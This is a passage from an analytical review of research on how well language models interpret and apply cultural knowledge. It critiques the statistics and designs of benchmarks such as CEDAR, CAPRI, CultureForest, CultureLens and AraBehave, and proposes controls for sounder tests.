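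They chose the right explanation 58.8% of the time, when guessing would have given 33%. They matched the American label for sentiment (positive, negative or neutral) 45.0% of the time and for emotion 48.9% of the time. No Americans took the multiple-choice test, so it is unclear how much of the shortfall is cultural. Sentiment allows a rough comparison, because on average 66.2% of the four American annotators agreed on the most common label. That figure counts each annotator's own vote, so a new American would match the label less often, and the cultural gap in sentiment is probably smaller than the apparent 21 points.

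Zhu and colleagues attribute the errors mainly to missing cultural knowledge. In line with this, the Chinese participants were significantly worse at judging sentiment for memes that GPT-4 had classed as requiring such knowledge. But they chose the right explanation more often for those memes (59.7%) than for the others (54.0%), the opposite of what missing knowledge would lead one to expect, though this difference was not significant.

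Chinese participants chose the Americans' guesses about misunderstandings in 17.1% of their answers and GPT-4's wrong explanations in 24.0%. Zhu and colleagues conclude that Americans are poor at anticipating how Chinese people will misread a meme. That may be true, but the Americans had guessed about other cultures in general, and GPT-4 may have written more plausible wrong answers. The study included no Chinese memes, so it did not test how well Americans would interpret them.

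Four models took the same test with no assigned role, in the role of a person native to the United States, and in the role of a person native to China. The table gives the percentage of answers that matched the American answer key.

| | Explanation: no role | As American | As Chinese | Emotion: no role | As American | As Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 75.4 | 72.7 | 72.3 | 84.3 | 84.5 | 82.6 |
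| Qwen2.5-VL | 68.8 | 67.9 | 69.5 | 65.1 | 79.4 | 74.3 |
| Llama 3.2 Vision | 55.2 | 47.8 | 44.8 | 32.4 | 42.2 | 41.7 |
| GLM-4V | 52.8 | 46.7 | 52.9 | 64.2 | 67.5 | 77.2 |
| Chinese participants | 58.8 | | | 48.9 | | |

A combined score, which also covers sentiment and the models' own written explanations, rose for every model in both roles. Zhu and colleagues take this as a sign that models can adapt to a cultural perspective. However, the American role lowered all four models' scores on explanations. Chinese readers scored about 59% on explanations and 49% on emotion, so a model that played a Chinese reader faithfully should have scored about the same. In that role, GPT-4o scored 72.3% and 82.6%, and Qwen and GLM moved further above the Chinese participants on emotion. The researchers had two Chinese readings of every meme and could have scored the Chinese role against those.

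### Crossing the writer's country with the reader's

Turdubaeva and Lee (2026), in *Dual Perspectives in Emotion Attribution*, varied the cultures of both the writer and the reader. They used students' descriptions, written in the 1990s, of events in which the students had felt joy, fear, anger, sadness, disgust, shame or guilt. The set had 350 descriptions from each of 15 countries, all in English. Six models named the emotion in every description, answering as a person from each of the 15 countries in turn, for a total of 472,500 answers.

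GPT-4o's accuracy varied widely with the writer's country. It named the right emotion for 62% of the Chinese events and 80% of those from Austria and Malawi. Changing the persona's country made almost no difference, with averages for the 15 personas between 72% and 75%. Accuracy averaged 74% when the persona came from the writer's country, the same as overall. China was a partial exception, since the Chinese persona got 67% of the Chinese events right.

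Turdubaeva and Lee asked the model what emotion the persona would feel, but scored its answer against what the writer had felt. If Indians would be angry about something that made a Swedish student ashamed, a model that correctly answered "anger" as an Indian would be marked wrong. The similar scores could therefore mean that the personas had no effect, or that they changed answers for the worse as often as for the better. The study would have needed human readers from the 15 countries to tell whether the changes were right. The low score for Chinese events is also hard to interpret, because it could reflect how Chinese students described emotions or meaning lost in translation.

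### Stability, extrapolability and steerability

*Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) makes the fullest sceptical case. It uses five leading models of the time, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to test three assumptions behind surveys of models' cultural values.

A stable result reflects the model and not the format of the test. Khan and colleagues gave the models 180 opinion questions and either reversed the order of the answer options or changed whether the model had to reply with a number or the full text. These changes often shifted the models' answers by more than the standard deviation between countries in people's answers, which was 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1. In an indirect test, GPT-4o rewrote job application letters in contrasting cultural tones, such as individualist and collectivist, and the models rated the applicants. Their preferences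 changed significantly on three of Hofstede's six cultural dimensions when they had to give reasons before the rating, and also on three when their role changed between hiring manager, job applicant and career coach.

Extrapolability means that agreement with a culture on a few issues predicts agreement on others. Khan and colleagues grouped 65 countries by their scores on all six dimensions, then regrouped them using fewer. With only a few dimensions, the new groups matched the originals little better than chance. The same was true of groups based on people's scores, so this is a limit of small surveys in general. *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (late 2025) bears more directly on models. In that study, personas worked better for people from the model's own country on a questionnaire about morality, but better for people from the other country on the World Values Survey.

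Steerability means that a prompt can make a model answer like people from a given culture. Khan and colleagues asked the models to answer the opinion questions as people from 15 countries. With a persona prompt from earlier research, the models' answers were 6.14 times as far from people's answers as different countries' answers were from each other. With a prompt that a program had optimized using examples of human answers, the ratio was 1.94. Khan and colleagues conclude that another country's people are a better guide to a culture than a model told to imitate it.

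The comparison is stricter than it seems if, as seems likely, each country's answers were averages, which vary less than individuals' answers do. If individuals' answers within a country have a standard deviation of 0.3 on the 0-to-1 scale, a citizen answering for herself would get a ratio between 2 and 3, so 1.94 would be quite respectable. Under the same assumption, someone answering at random would get a ratio below 4. A ratio of 6.14 therefore suggests some further fault, perhaps in how the models or the scoring handled the scale.

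Khan and colleagues also show that adding a neutral option can change the preferences a model appears to have. An earlier study had reported that GPT-4o valued lives in some countries above lives in others. GPT-4o again showed preferences when Khan and colleagues forced it to choose, but when they added a neutral option, it chose that option in every comparison between the 11 countries.

### Reliable answers that may still be wrong

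Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, separate the sources of this instability. They asked 12 models ten questions from international value surveys, on subjects such as happiness, abortion and national pride. Researchers use these questions to place countries on a two-dimensional map of values. Nguyen and Ahmad repeated one prompt ten times to measure random variation, and tried 30 versions that differed in tone (neutral, friendly or combative) and in how they described the respondent. For each model and question they calculated

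*NSR* = (*σ_seed* + *σ_prompt*) / *σ_culture*.

The numerator of this noise-to-signal ratio contains the standard deviations across repeated runs and across prompts, and the denominator is the standard deviation between the models' average answers. A ratio above 1 means the noise is larger than the typical difference between models, which was true in 49 of 117 cases (42%). A change of tone alone moved one model by 2.4 units on the map, about the distance between some countries.

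*σ_culture* is misleadingly named, because it measures differences between models, not between countries. If 12 models all gave nearly the same answer, the ratio could be high even with very little noise. The 42% therefore shows how often the survey fails to distinguish between models. A test that compares two cultures would need the difference between those cultures in the denominator.

Nguyen and Ahmad caution that a low ratio shows only reliability (getting a similar result each time), not validity. Bathroom scales that always read five kilograms too high are reliable but not valid.

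A model can answer consistently and still misrepresent cultural differences. In *Calibrated to Whom?*, Asseri and Asseri (2026) gave a value survey to JEV, a model that returns a probability for each answer instead of writing text. Its answers to repeated questions were almost identical, with a reliability of 0.997 out of 1. They then compared its Saudi and American personas with the two countries' published Hofstede scores, using the same projection as the shift score for label distributions. JEV's shift covered 87% of the published difference in English and 62% in Arabic. But the full difference between its personas departed from the published difference by about 60% of the latter's size, mainly because the Saudi personas scored lower than the American ones on long-term orientation, while the published Saudi score is higher. The published scores are an imperfect standard because they come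 from different years and versions of the survey, but repeating the questions more often would not have brought JEV's answers closer to them.

### When names and wording look like culture

Open-ended answers raise another problem, because a model can make a story look Chinese just by calling the heroine Grandma Li. In *Beyond Surface Cues*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) audited 89,253 outputs from 12 models in English, French and Chinese, mostly short stories and news reports about people in 18 occupations. Other models extracted the cultural references, such as foods, festivals, places and names, and rated their relevance to each language's cultural setting. In all three languages, they rated the references most relevant to the setting associated with the text's own language, which looks like evidence that the 12 models adapt.

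Feng and colleagues then trained a classifier to guess the original language from a single reference. It was right 99.1% of the time with the original wording, 72.1% after translation into English and 55.8% after a program also masked the names, compared with 33.3% by chance. The first figure is unsurprising because the wording itself can reveal the language, as "Noël" does. About a third of the classifier's advantage over chance seems to have remained after translation and masking. This may understate what the models contributed, because names of places and institutions can be real cultural content. However, only 6.6% of the stories and reports contained any reference that counted, and mentioning a few dishes and festivals does not show that a model tells a story as people in that culture would.

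### Which objections reach tests of interpretation

Some of these criticisms apply mainly to value surveys. Asking a model for its own values assumes that it has some. In an interpretive test, the designer can instead ask how a particular group reads a scene and compare the model's answer with the group's own reading. If the designer has human readings of the same items, they can replace maps of values and published country scores, which avoids the problems with both. Refusals should also matter less. Llama 3.1 8B would not answer Nguyen and Ahmad's questions about abortion and homosexuality, but few models would refuse to say how someone feels about white lanterns.

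The extrapolation problem arises again if a designer concludes that a model understands Japanese humour or politeness because it predicts Japanese readers' emotions well.

Wording, answer order and random variation affect the results of any test that uses a prompt. Leaving out a neutral option, as CEDAR does, also affects results. Steerability may be a bigger problem for interpretive tests than for value surveys, because a survey can be run without a persona, but an interpretive test has to specify a standpoint somehow.

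More recent evidence from images supports this. When Lee and colleagues asked models to rate disputed Chinese and American images, the culture named in the persona clearly affected the ratings, but the language of the prompt and the amount of detail in the persona had very little effect. Even with an American persona, though, the models' ratings of Chinese images averaged −0.20 on a scale where −1 is the Chinese annotators' consensus and +1 is the Americans'. Five of the six models stayed on the Chinese side of the midpoint whatever the persona. Adding five example ratings from either group of annotators moved the average further from the Americans. All six models are newer than those Khan and colleagues tested, so the problem is not confined to older models.

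### Controls for a sound test

A designer can deal with many of these problems by changing things that should not matter and measuring how much the answers move.

**Paraphrases and repeated runs.** Repeating one prompt many times reduces random variation but not the effect of its wording. Suppose a model answers "mourning" about half the time, and the difference between its Japanese and American readings varies across paraphrases with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. With one wording and 100 runs per group, the 95% margin of error is about 33 points. Spreading the same 100 runs per group over ten wordings reduces it to about 17 points. Setting the temperature to 0, as Turdubaeva and Lee did, hides the random variation without showing what the model would usually say.

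Fourteen emotions have too many possible orders to test them all, but the designer can rotate the list of answer options so that each emotion appears once in each position. The designer should use the same rotations for every cultural group and include a neutral option in at least one version.

Tests of cultural personas also need an irrelevant persona for comparison, because any persona may change how carefully a model answers. In *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?*, telling a model to answer as a professor raised accuracy by as much as 12.8 points but lowered it for another model. Khan and colleagues' job roles come close to a control for this, though a hiring manager and an applicant might have good reasons to disagree. A cleaner pair would be someone born on a Tuesday and someone born on a Thursday. If their answers differ as much as those of the Japanese and American personas,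 the test has not detected a cultural difference. If the professor persona matches Japanese readers as well as the Japanese persona does, little of the improvement comes from specifying a Japanese persona.

Before people or models judge an open-ended reading, the designer can replace its names and translate it into a common language. These changes may also remove real content, so it is best to report scores with and without them.

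These controls can show that a cultural cue has a consistent effect of its own, but showing that the effect is right requires readings from the group concerned. Won and Hu's main results, for example, held up with other wordings of the persona, stricter translations and a second model judge, but these checks could not replace answers from native speakers.

### Should a model guess where its user comes from?

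A tester can state a standpoint, but most people who use a chatbot do not mention theirs. Turdubaeva and Lee recommend that systems infer it from signals such as the user's location, native language and writing style. Someone in Lisbon who asks about "the republican revolution", for example, would probably want the model to infer that she means Portugal's. One reason to infer a standpoint is that there is no neutral alternative. In *Steering LLMs for Culturally Localized Generation* (2026), 60% of the answers to prompts that left the culture implicit were closest to the United States or the United Kingdom.

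In *Presumed Cultural Identity* (2025), Pawar, Arora and colleagues found that models make strong assumptions about people's culture from their names. These assumptions can be wrong, because a name may reflect a grandparent's country, a mixed family or a childhood spent somewhere else. In a conversation between people, other clues would usually correct the mistake, but a chatbot may have little information besides the name.

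What counts as a fault also depends on which default a researcher thinks is right. *Mitigating Cross-Lingual Cultural Inconsistencies in LLMs via Consensus-Driven Preference Optimisation* (2026) treats cultural differences between a model's answers in different languages as inconsistencies to reduce. An interpretive benchmark that uses prompt language as the cue for cultural standpoint would reward some of the same differences. Both approaches can be reasonable, because a bilingual user who asks the same question in two languages may want the same answer, while someone who speaks only Swahili may be poorly served by an answer that suits readers everywhere equally.

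Suppose a chatbot has to give one reading of a scene, and the user belongs either to group A, where 70% see mourning and 20% see calm, or to group B, where 10% see mourning and 60% see calm. "Mourning" is the better guess if the chance that the user belongs to A is above 50%. But even when a cue raises that chance to 80%, the user will share the reading only 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 58% of the time. Guessing the group helps on average, but it still gives about two users in five a reading they don't share, and most of those users do belong to A. Models that exaggerate differences between groups would make this worse by presenting the reading as nearly universal.

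Some errors are also more serious than others. A user may barely notice an unsuitable recipe, but may resent being told how people with her surname grieve. A model can often avoid choosing between readings by asking where the user is or by mentioning both, although users will tire of being asked questions with every request. A benchmark will mark both of these responses wrong if it accepts only the reading associated with the group suggested by its cues.

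## Whether knowledge scores predict culturally adapted answers

A survey can answer the question about viewers in Japan, one of the three about the white lanterns. A sceptic can make a similar argument about the reading a chatbot should give the user from Kyoto. If most people there feel grief on seeing the scene, a model that fails to predict this is missing a fact. On this view, an interpretive benchmark is only a knowledge benchmark with harder questions.

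Some researchers already treat shared opinions as knowledge. Pothugunta and Lalor analysed models' survey answers together with people's. They described the answers that people in a country share as cultural knowledge, and scored each model by how closely it agreed with those answers.

The usual reply is that a model can have a fact and fail to use it. To answer the user who mentioned Kyoto, the model has to work out whose standpoint matters, recall a custom that nobody has mentioned and recognise that the custom is relevant to this picture. It could fail at any of these steps and still correctly answer the question about viewers in Japan. The sceptic can accept this but argue that the extra steps are ordinary reasoning and not especially cultural.

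Researchers can test the reply by putting the facts in the prompt. If the errors disappear, the model lacked the facts or had not recalled them. If they remain, it has trouble applying them. The result depends on how much the researcher supplies, though. A model told that people in Japan use white lanterns at funerals still has to infer grief, but one told that 70% of Japanese viewers feel grief has been given the answer.

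Researchers can also check whether knowledge scores and adaptation scores rank models in the same order. If the models with the highest knowledge scores also adapt their answers best, a knowledge test alone is enough for choosing between them. The test could still mislead a developer about how well any of them adapts, since every model might identify 90% of the customs correctly but apply only 30%.

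### The right country and the wrong units

CAPRI, the dataset behind *LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding* (June 2026), has 4,992 conversations set in ten countries. Most end with a question about a measurement. For example, a user shows the chatbot a picture of a thermometer and asks what the temperature is. An American should get the answer in Fahrenheit and a French user in Celsius. The user may not say where they live, but might mention shopping at Fnac, a French chain, or give a phone number in the French format. Units are standard within a country, so these questions have a right answer that doesn't depend on generalizing about what French people think.

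The researchers tested separately whether models could name the user's country and whether they used its units. After one cue, the best model in each family named the country about 80% of the time, but its choice of units improved much more slowly. With two cues, these models named the country almost perfectly but still lagged on units.

Telling the models to work out the user's background before answering closed much of this gap. The instruction contained no information about units or currencies, so the models must already have known which ones each country uses. A knowledge test asking which countries use Celsius would probably not have revealed the problem.

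This supports the reply to the sceptic, but it doesn't show that the models lacked an ability. One instruction was enough for the largest models, and letting a model reason before it answered helped even when the prompt didn't mention culture, so the gap may partly reflect what models do by default. The smaller Qwen and Gemma models kept a clear gap even with the instruction, which looks more like a limit on ability.

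The overall accuracy on units also combines questions that require very different amounts of adaptation. A model that always uses Celsius is right for nine of the ten countries, while one that always uses US dollars, as Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did when it had no cues, is right for only one.

People found the task harder than one might expect. Annotators who had lived in a given country chose the right unit over 85% of the time when the cues pointed to that country, but averaged a little above 75% when the cues pointed to an American user.

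### Is 6 PM afternoon or evening?

In 1,320 of the conversations, the model instead has to say what time of day a picture shows or how much of something there is. It chooses a word such as "afternoon" or "evening", "few" or "some". Earlier research had found cultural differences in how people use such words, so this is the part of CAPRI closest to interpretation. With no answer key, the study calculated how far a model's answers diverge between countries:

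*D* = (1/45) Σ Pr(*y_B* ≠ *y_B′*).

Here *B* and *B′* are two of the ten countries, *y_B* is the word the model gives a user from *B*, and the sum covers all 45 pairs of countries. If a model gives "evening" to users from eight countries and "afternoon" to users from the other two, the words differ for 8 × 2 = 16 pairs, and *D* is 16/45, or about 0.36.

*D* generally rose as the conversations included more cues, and it was higher when models were prompted to consider the user's background. But a model that picked one of five words at random would have a *D* of about 0.80, so a higher *D* is not necessarily better.

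The cues changed few answers. When the user stated their country, Gemini gave a different word in 8.6% of conversations and Qwen3-VL-32B in 2.6%. The researchers did not ask people in the ten countries how they would answer, so we can't tell whether the models changed too few answers. If 50 people in each country had chosen a word for each picture, the researchers could have used a shift score to check whether the models' answers changed in the same direction as people's.

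### Applying three norms at once

*CultureForest* (June 2026) contains 5,378 multiple-choice questions about everyday behaviour in 53 countries and regions. Each question draws on three norms from the Cultural Atlas, such as that bargaining is an acceptable way to negotiate in Afghanistan. Only one of the four options respects all three.

In the easy version, the model picks that option. The medium version uses the same format as CulturalBench-Hard, in which the model makes four separate judgments and must get them all right. The hard version has no options, so the model writes its own answer. The table gives results for six of the 14 leading systems tested. It also gives the accuracy per judgment that would produce each medium score if a model's errors were independent.

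| Model | Easy (%) | Medium (%) | Implied accuracy per judgment (%) | Hard (−100 to 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 92.4 | 53.3 | 85 | 51.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 91.6 | 52.2 | 85 | 56.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 96.3 | 50.6 | 84 | 57.1 |
| OpenAI o3 | 91.5 | 50.6 | 84 | 59.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.0 | 31.4 | 75 | 34.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 94.0 | 25.0 | 71 | 50.7 |

The scoring again explains much of the fall from over 90% to about half or less. A model that judges each option correctly 85% of the time would get all four right only 52% of the time (0.85⁴) if its errors were independent. Independence is only a rough assumption, and it clearly fails for some small models. Phi-3.5-mini scored 0.5%, far below the 6.25% expected from guessing, perhaps because it usually gave all four options the same verdict.

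The hard scores are point totals rescaled to run from −100 to 100, not percentages. A small model trained for the task classifies each answer as satisfying a norm, violating it or doing neither. The answer gains one point for each norm it satisfies, loses one point for each it violates and loses half a point for each it neither satisfies nor violates. Norms that people can sometimes break count for half as much.

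The score of 51.3 therefore means that GPT-5.2 satisfied about two-thirds of the norms, left most of the others unaddressed and violated fewer than 1%. Someone giving sensible advice might also leave out one of three customs, so it is hard to say how much of the shortfall is a fault.

*CultureForest* also tries to separate knowledge of cultural norms from the ability to use them. A model passes the knowledge check for a norm if it labels the norm true and the opposite statement false. Leading models did better on questions for which they passed the check on at least two of the three norms. Yet GPT-5.2, which had the highest medium score, passed the check on the fewest norms among the leading models. It may be unusually good at using the knowledge it has, or it may be less likely to agree with unqualified generalizations about a country, in which case the check understates its knowledge.

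The researchers then put all three norms in the prompt. Every model's medium score improved, but the leading models stayed in roughly the same order. The differences between them therefore can't come only from which norms they know. They could still come from general reasoning. A useful control would be to supply three arbitrary rules, such as those of an invented club. If models had as much trouble with these, the difficulty would have little to do with culture.

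### When the prompt supplies the answer

*The Culture Within* tests models on one cultural norm at a time. Its benchmark, CultureLens, has 9,261 scenarios from 75 countries. In one, a guest at a birthday party in Indonesia hands the host a wrapped present, and the model has to say what the host should do. The documented custom is to set the present aside and open it later. Models either choose between two options or write their own advice, which two other models compare with the custom.

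The next table shows how often three models' answers matched the documented custom. The first three columns of figures cover prompts that gave only the country. The last two cover written answers to prompts that also stated the real custom or its opposite.

| Model | Chosen (%) | Chosen, corrected for guessing (%) | Written (%) | Written, real custom stated (%) | Written, opposite stated (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
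| Llama 3.1 8B | 75.6 | 51.2 | 58.2 | 92.6 | 17.6 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 83.7 | 67.4 | 63.2 | 93.1 | 16.2 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 87.3 | 74.6 | 74.5 | 95.5 | 42.9 |

The paper concludes that models choose the documented behaviour from two options far more often than they produce it in written answers. But guessing inflates scores on two-option questions, as it does on Global PIQA. If a model guesses whenever it doesn't know the answer, the percentage of answers it knows is twice its score, minus 100. Corrected this way, the scores average 64%, compared with 65% for written answers, so guessing could account for the whole gap.

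Stating the real custom raised the written scores above 92%. This is roughly what the sceptic would predict, since the models mostly gave the right advice once they had the fact. However, a norm that people in Indonesia don't open presents immediately is almost the answer itself, so the model has little left to work out.

The results with the opposite custom support the reply. Models often followed the false statement even on scenarios they had answered correctly when given only the country. When the researchers blocked the internal connections through which the false statement could affect the answer, Llama and Gemma answered 89% and 86% of those scenarios correctly, so they still had the knowledge but had not used it when they followed the false statement.

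Testing models by supplying facts also has a weakness. A model may simply repeat the custom stated in the prompt, so a high score partly measures how closely the model follows the prompt.

In *CCBENCH*, Varadarajan, Yerukola and colleagues (2026) found that supplying the facts helped much less with medical advice. They created 60 fictional patients from six cultures, including Afghan, Māori and Vietnamese. Each patient follows some of their culture's norms and avoids others. A model reads 18 earlier conversations that reveal these preferences indirectly, then answers the patient's health questions. A second model checks each answer against a list of suitable adjustments, such as involving the family in a decision.

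Given only the conversations, GPT-5.2 made 6.5% of the adjustments for norms that patients followed and 51.7% of those for norms they avoided. When the prompt stated every preference, the rates were 22.2% and 50.9%. Varadarajan and colleagues combine the two rates with a harmonic mean, which stays low if either rate is low. GPT-5.2's score rose from 0.115 to 0.309. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best score with the preferences stated, at 0.318.

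Some of the failure may come from the scoring. GPT-5.2 met 47.3% of the requirements about avoided norms without seeing any conversation, probably because advice that doesn't mention a custom can count as avoiding it. A good answer to a question about a rash might leave out most of a patient's preferences about family, food and how doctors should speak. In a check of 50 answers, the judging model agreed with one human annotator only 64% of the time and with the other only 62%.

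Despite these problems, the difference from CultureLens is large. Supplying the facts seems to work best when a single norm nearly gives the answer, and less well when a model has to combine several norms or account for them while answering a question about something else.

### Equal scores for opposite reasons

A model can also get the facts right but present them in a way its readers dislike. In *Beyond Cultural Knowledge*, Altinisik, Mubarek and colleagues (2026) had native Arabic speakers rate six models' answers to 1,623 prompts on topics such as religion, family and reputation. Three people rated each answer from 1 to 5 for cultural appropriateness and explained why. The benchmark, AraBehave, contains 29,214 ratings.

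Gemini 3.1 and Fanar 2.0, a model built for Arabic speakers, had nearly the same average rating (3.84 and 3.83), but raters had different complaints about them. Of the explanations for Gemini's low ratings, 28% mentioned a secular or Western framing and 6% mentioned an error of fact or scripture. For Fanar, the figures were 6% and 29%, and the errors included misquoted verses and invented sayings of the Prophet. A factual test might catch many of Fanar's errors but would miss most of the objections to Gemini.

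Instructing Gemini to answer from Arab cultural norms raised its score to 4.57. As in CAPRI, the instruction supplied no new facts, so Gemini seems to have already had the knowledge it needed. However, the 4.57 appears to come from a scoring model trained on the human ratings, not from human raters. The scoring model's scores correlated with human ratings at 0.74 for systems it had not seen in training.

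AraBehave measures how well an answer fits widely recognized norms. Some raters marked answers down for presenting both sides of what they considered a settled matter, though other readers might prefer such answers. On the most contested prompts, raters split between scores of 1 and 5, with coherent reasons for both. The comparison may also be a little unfair to Fanar, because about 63% of the prompts came from complaints by users of Fanar's chat service.

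### Two tests, or one test in two formats?

In 1959, Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske set out what is now a standard way for psychologists to check whether two tests measure different qualities. A test has convergent validity if its scores correlate strongly with scores on other tests of the same quality, even in different formats. It has discriminant validity if its scores correlate less strongly with scores on tests of other qualities, even in the same format.

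To apply this to culture, a researcher would need at least four tests, with a multiple-choice test and a free-answer test each for knowledge and interpretation. If interpretation is distinct from knowledge, the two interpretation tests should rank models more similarly than two tests that share only a format.

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, adapted the method to 56 benchmarks and 53 models. None of their categories covers culture, but their results suggest that such a comparison could easily go wrong. A knowledge test and a reasoning test ranked models about as similarly as two reasoning tests did. Across reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks, a shared format predicted similar rankings about twice as well as a shared subject. Using another model to mark the answers had an especially strong effect.

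Most comparisons of cultural knowledge and behaviour also change the format. For example, *CultureForest* compares multiple-choice answers with free-form answers marked by a model. If the rankings differ, the cause could be the format rather than the ability.

General ability can make scores on unrelated tests correlate. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that because larger models do better on so many tests, an attempt to extract one underlying ability from their scores may only measure model size. *Gold vs. Translation* (2026) raises a similar concern about a review of over 2,000 multilingual benchmarks. The review found that locally written tests matched human preferences better than translated ones did, but it did not control for how strong each model was overall.

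A partial correlation can remove this influence. If *K* is a knowledge score, *I* an interpretation score and *G* a measure of general ability, the correlation between *K* and *I* with *G* held constant is

*r_KI·G* = (*r_KI* − *r_KG r_IG*) / √[(1 − *r_KG*²)(1 − *r_IG*²)].

Suppose knowledge and interpretation scores correlate at 0.80, and their correlations with general ability are 0.90 and 0.85 respectively. The partial correlation between them, controlling for general ability, is then (0.80 − 0.765)/0.23, or about 0.15. General ability would account for almost all of the apparently strong link between the two cultural scores.

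In *CultureForest*'s published scores, the rank correlation between the easy (multiple-choice) and hard (free-answer) versions depends heavily on which models are included. It is about 0.5 across all 19 systems, but about −0.1 without the five small models. OpenAI o3, for instance, came last of the 14 leading systems on the easy version and first on the hard one. The easy scores of those 14 systems range only from 91.5% to 96.3%, so a few errors in the answer key could affect their order. Still, a developer choosing among leading models would learn almost nothing from the multiple-choice scores about how the models would do on the free-answer version.

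He, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The "Knowledge-Behavior Gap" in Cultural Taboo Safety of Large Language Models*, tested whether 12 models knew cultural taboos and whether they respected them in their answers. A knowledge question asks, for example, whether one can give a Chinese man a green hat, which in Chinese culture suggests that his wife is unfaithful. A trap question hides the taboo in a harmless-looking request. In English, the rank correlation between knowing the taboos and avoiding the traps was about 0.27. With only 12 models, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from −0.4 to 0.7.

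Taken alone, GPT-4o mini gave an unsafe answer for 71% of the taboos it recognized and 73% of those it didn't, so recognizing a taboo made almost no difference. But the standard for recognition may have been lenient, because the model counted as recognizing about 95% of the taboos although it answered only 76% of the knowledge questions correctly.

### Knowing a country and agreeing with it

In *Speak vs. Know*, Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2026) measured how accurately six models answered BLEnD's questions about different countries and how closely the models' answers to a value survey matched each country's. They then calculated the correlation between the two measures for each model. The correlations ranged from 0.49 to 0.86, depending on the model, the BLEnD format and how they obtained the survey answers.

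These figures compare 11 countries within one model. They suggest that a model's answers are closer to those of people in countries it knows more about, but not that models with more knowledge match people better. Having more text available about a country could raise both scores. With 11 countries, a correlation of 0.60 is compatible with a true value from about 0 to 0.88. The models seem to have answered this survey without being told which country to represent, so the results provide little evidence about adaptation.

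Another part of the study comes closer to comparing a question about how a group would react with a request for an interpretation. Three models estimated what percentage of people in a country would choose each survey answer. They also chose one answer as if they were a typical respondent from that country. On 37% of the questions, they chose a different answer from the one they had given the highest percentage.

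A model can therefore describe a group one way and behave as if the group were different. But neither method was clearly better at finding the group's most common answer. Some of the mismatches may also be between two answers that are almost equally common, since many survey questions divide people fairly evenly. On those questions, a small change in a model's estimates can alter which answer comes first.

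Random error can also make two abilities look more separate than they are. If a knowledge test has a reliability of 0.8 and an interpretive test 0.5, their scores will correlate at only √(0.8 × 0.5) = 0.63 even if the underlying abilities are perfectly correlated. Cultural scores can be very noisy, as Nguyen and Ahmad found with value surveys.

### Good manners without understanding

Most of these studies test whether a model behaves appropriately. CAPRI's measurement questions have a correct unit, and CultureForest and CultureLens have norms written in advance. A model can advise an Indonesian host to set a present aside without understanding how the guest would interpret a host who tore off the wrapping. It could also understand that reaction and still give advice that broke another rule. So evidence that models fail to apply customs is not yet evidence that they misread scenes.

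CEDAR does test interpretation, and the best model matched the majority label on only 47% of its text items. But Dai and colleagues did not also test whether the models knew the customs in those scenes. When a model misses the grief in the lantern picture, its answer doesn't show whether it didn't know the fact about funerals, knew the fact but not how people react, or knew both and failed to use them.

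Researchers could separate these explanations by asking every model all three lantern questions about each scene. If a model gets the custom wrong, the sceptic's explanation is enough. If it gets the custom right but misjudges how most viewers in Japan would react, it may lack a fact about their feelings. Evidence for the reply would have to come from cases in which a model answers both questions correctly and still gives the user from Kyoto a reading that few people there share. Even then, the researchers would have to check that the model does better on equally indirect questions that have nothing to do with culture.

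Such a study would need 10,000 human labels if 50 people from each of two cultural groups labeled each of 100 scenes. At the $1.63 per label that Ayad and colleagues paid, the labels would cost about $16,000, and researchers could reuse them for every new model.
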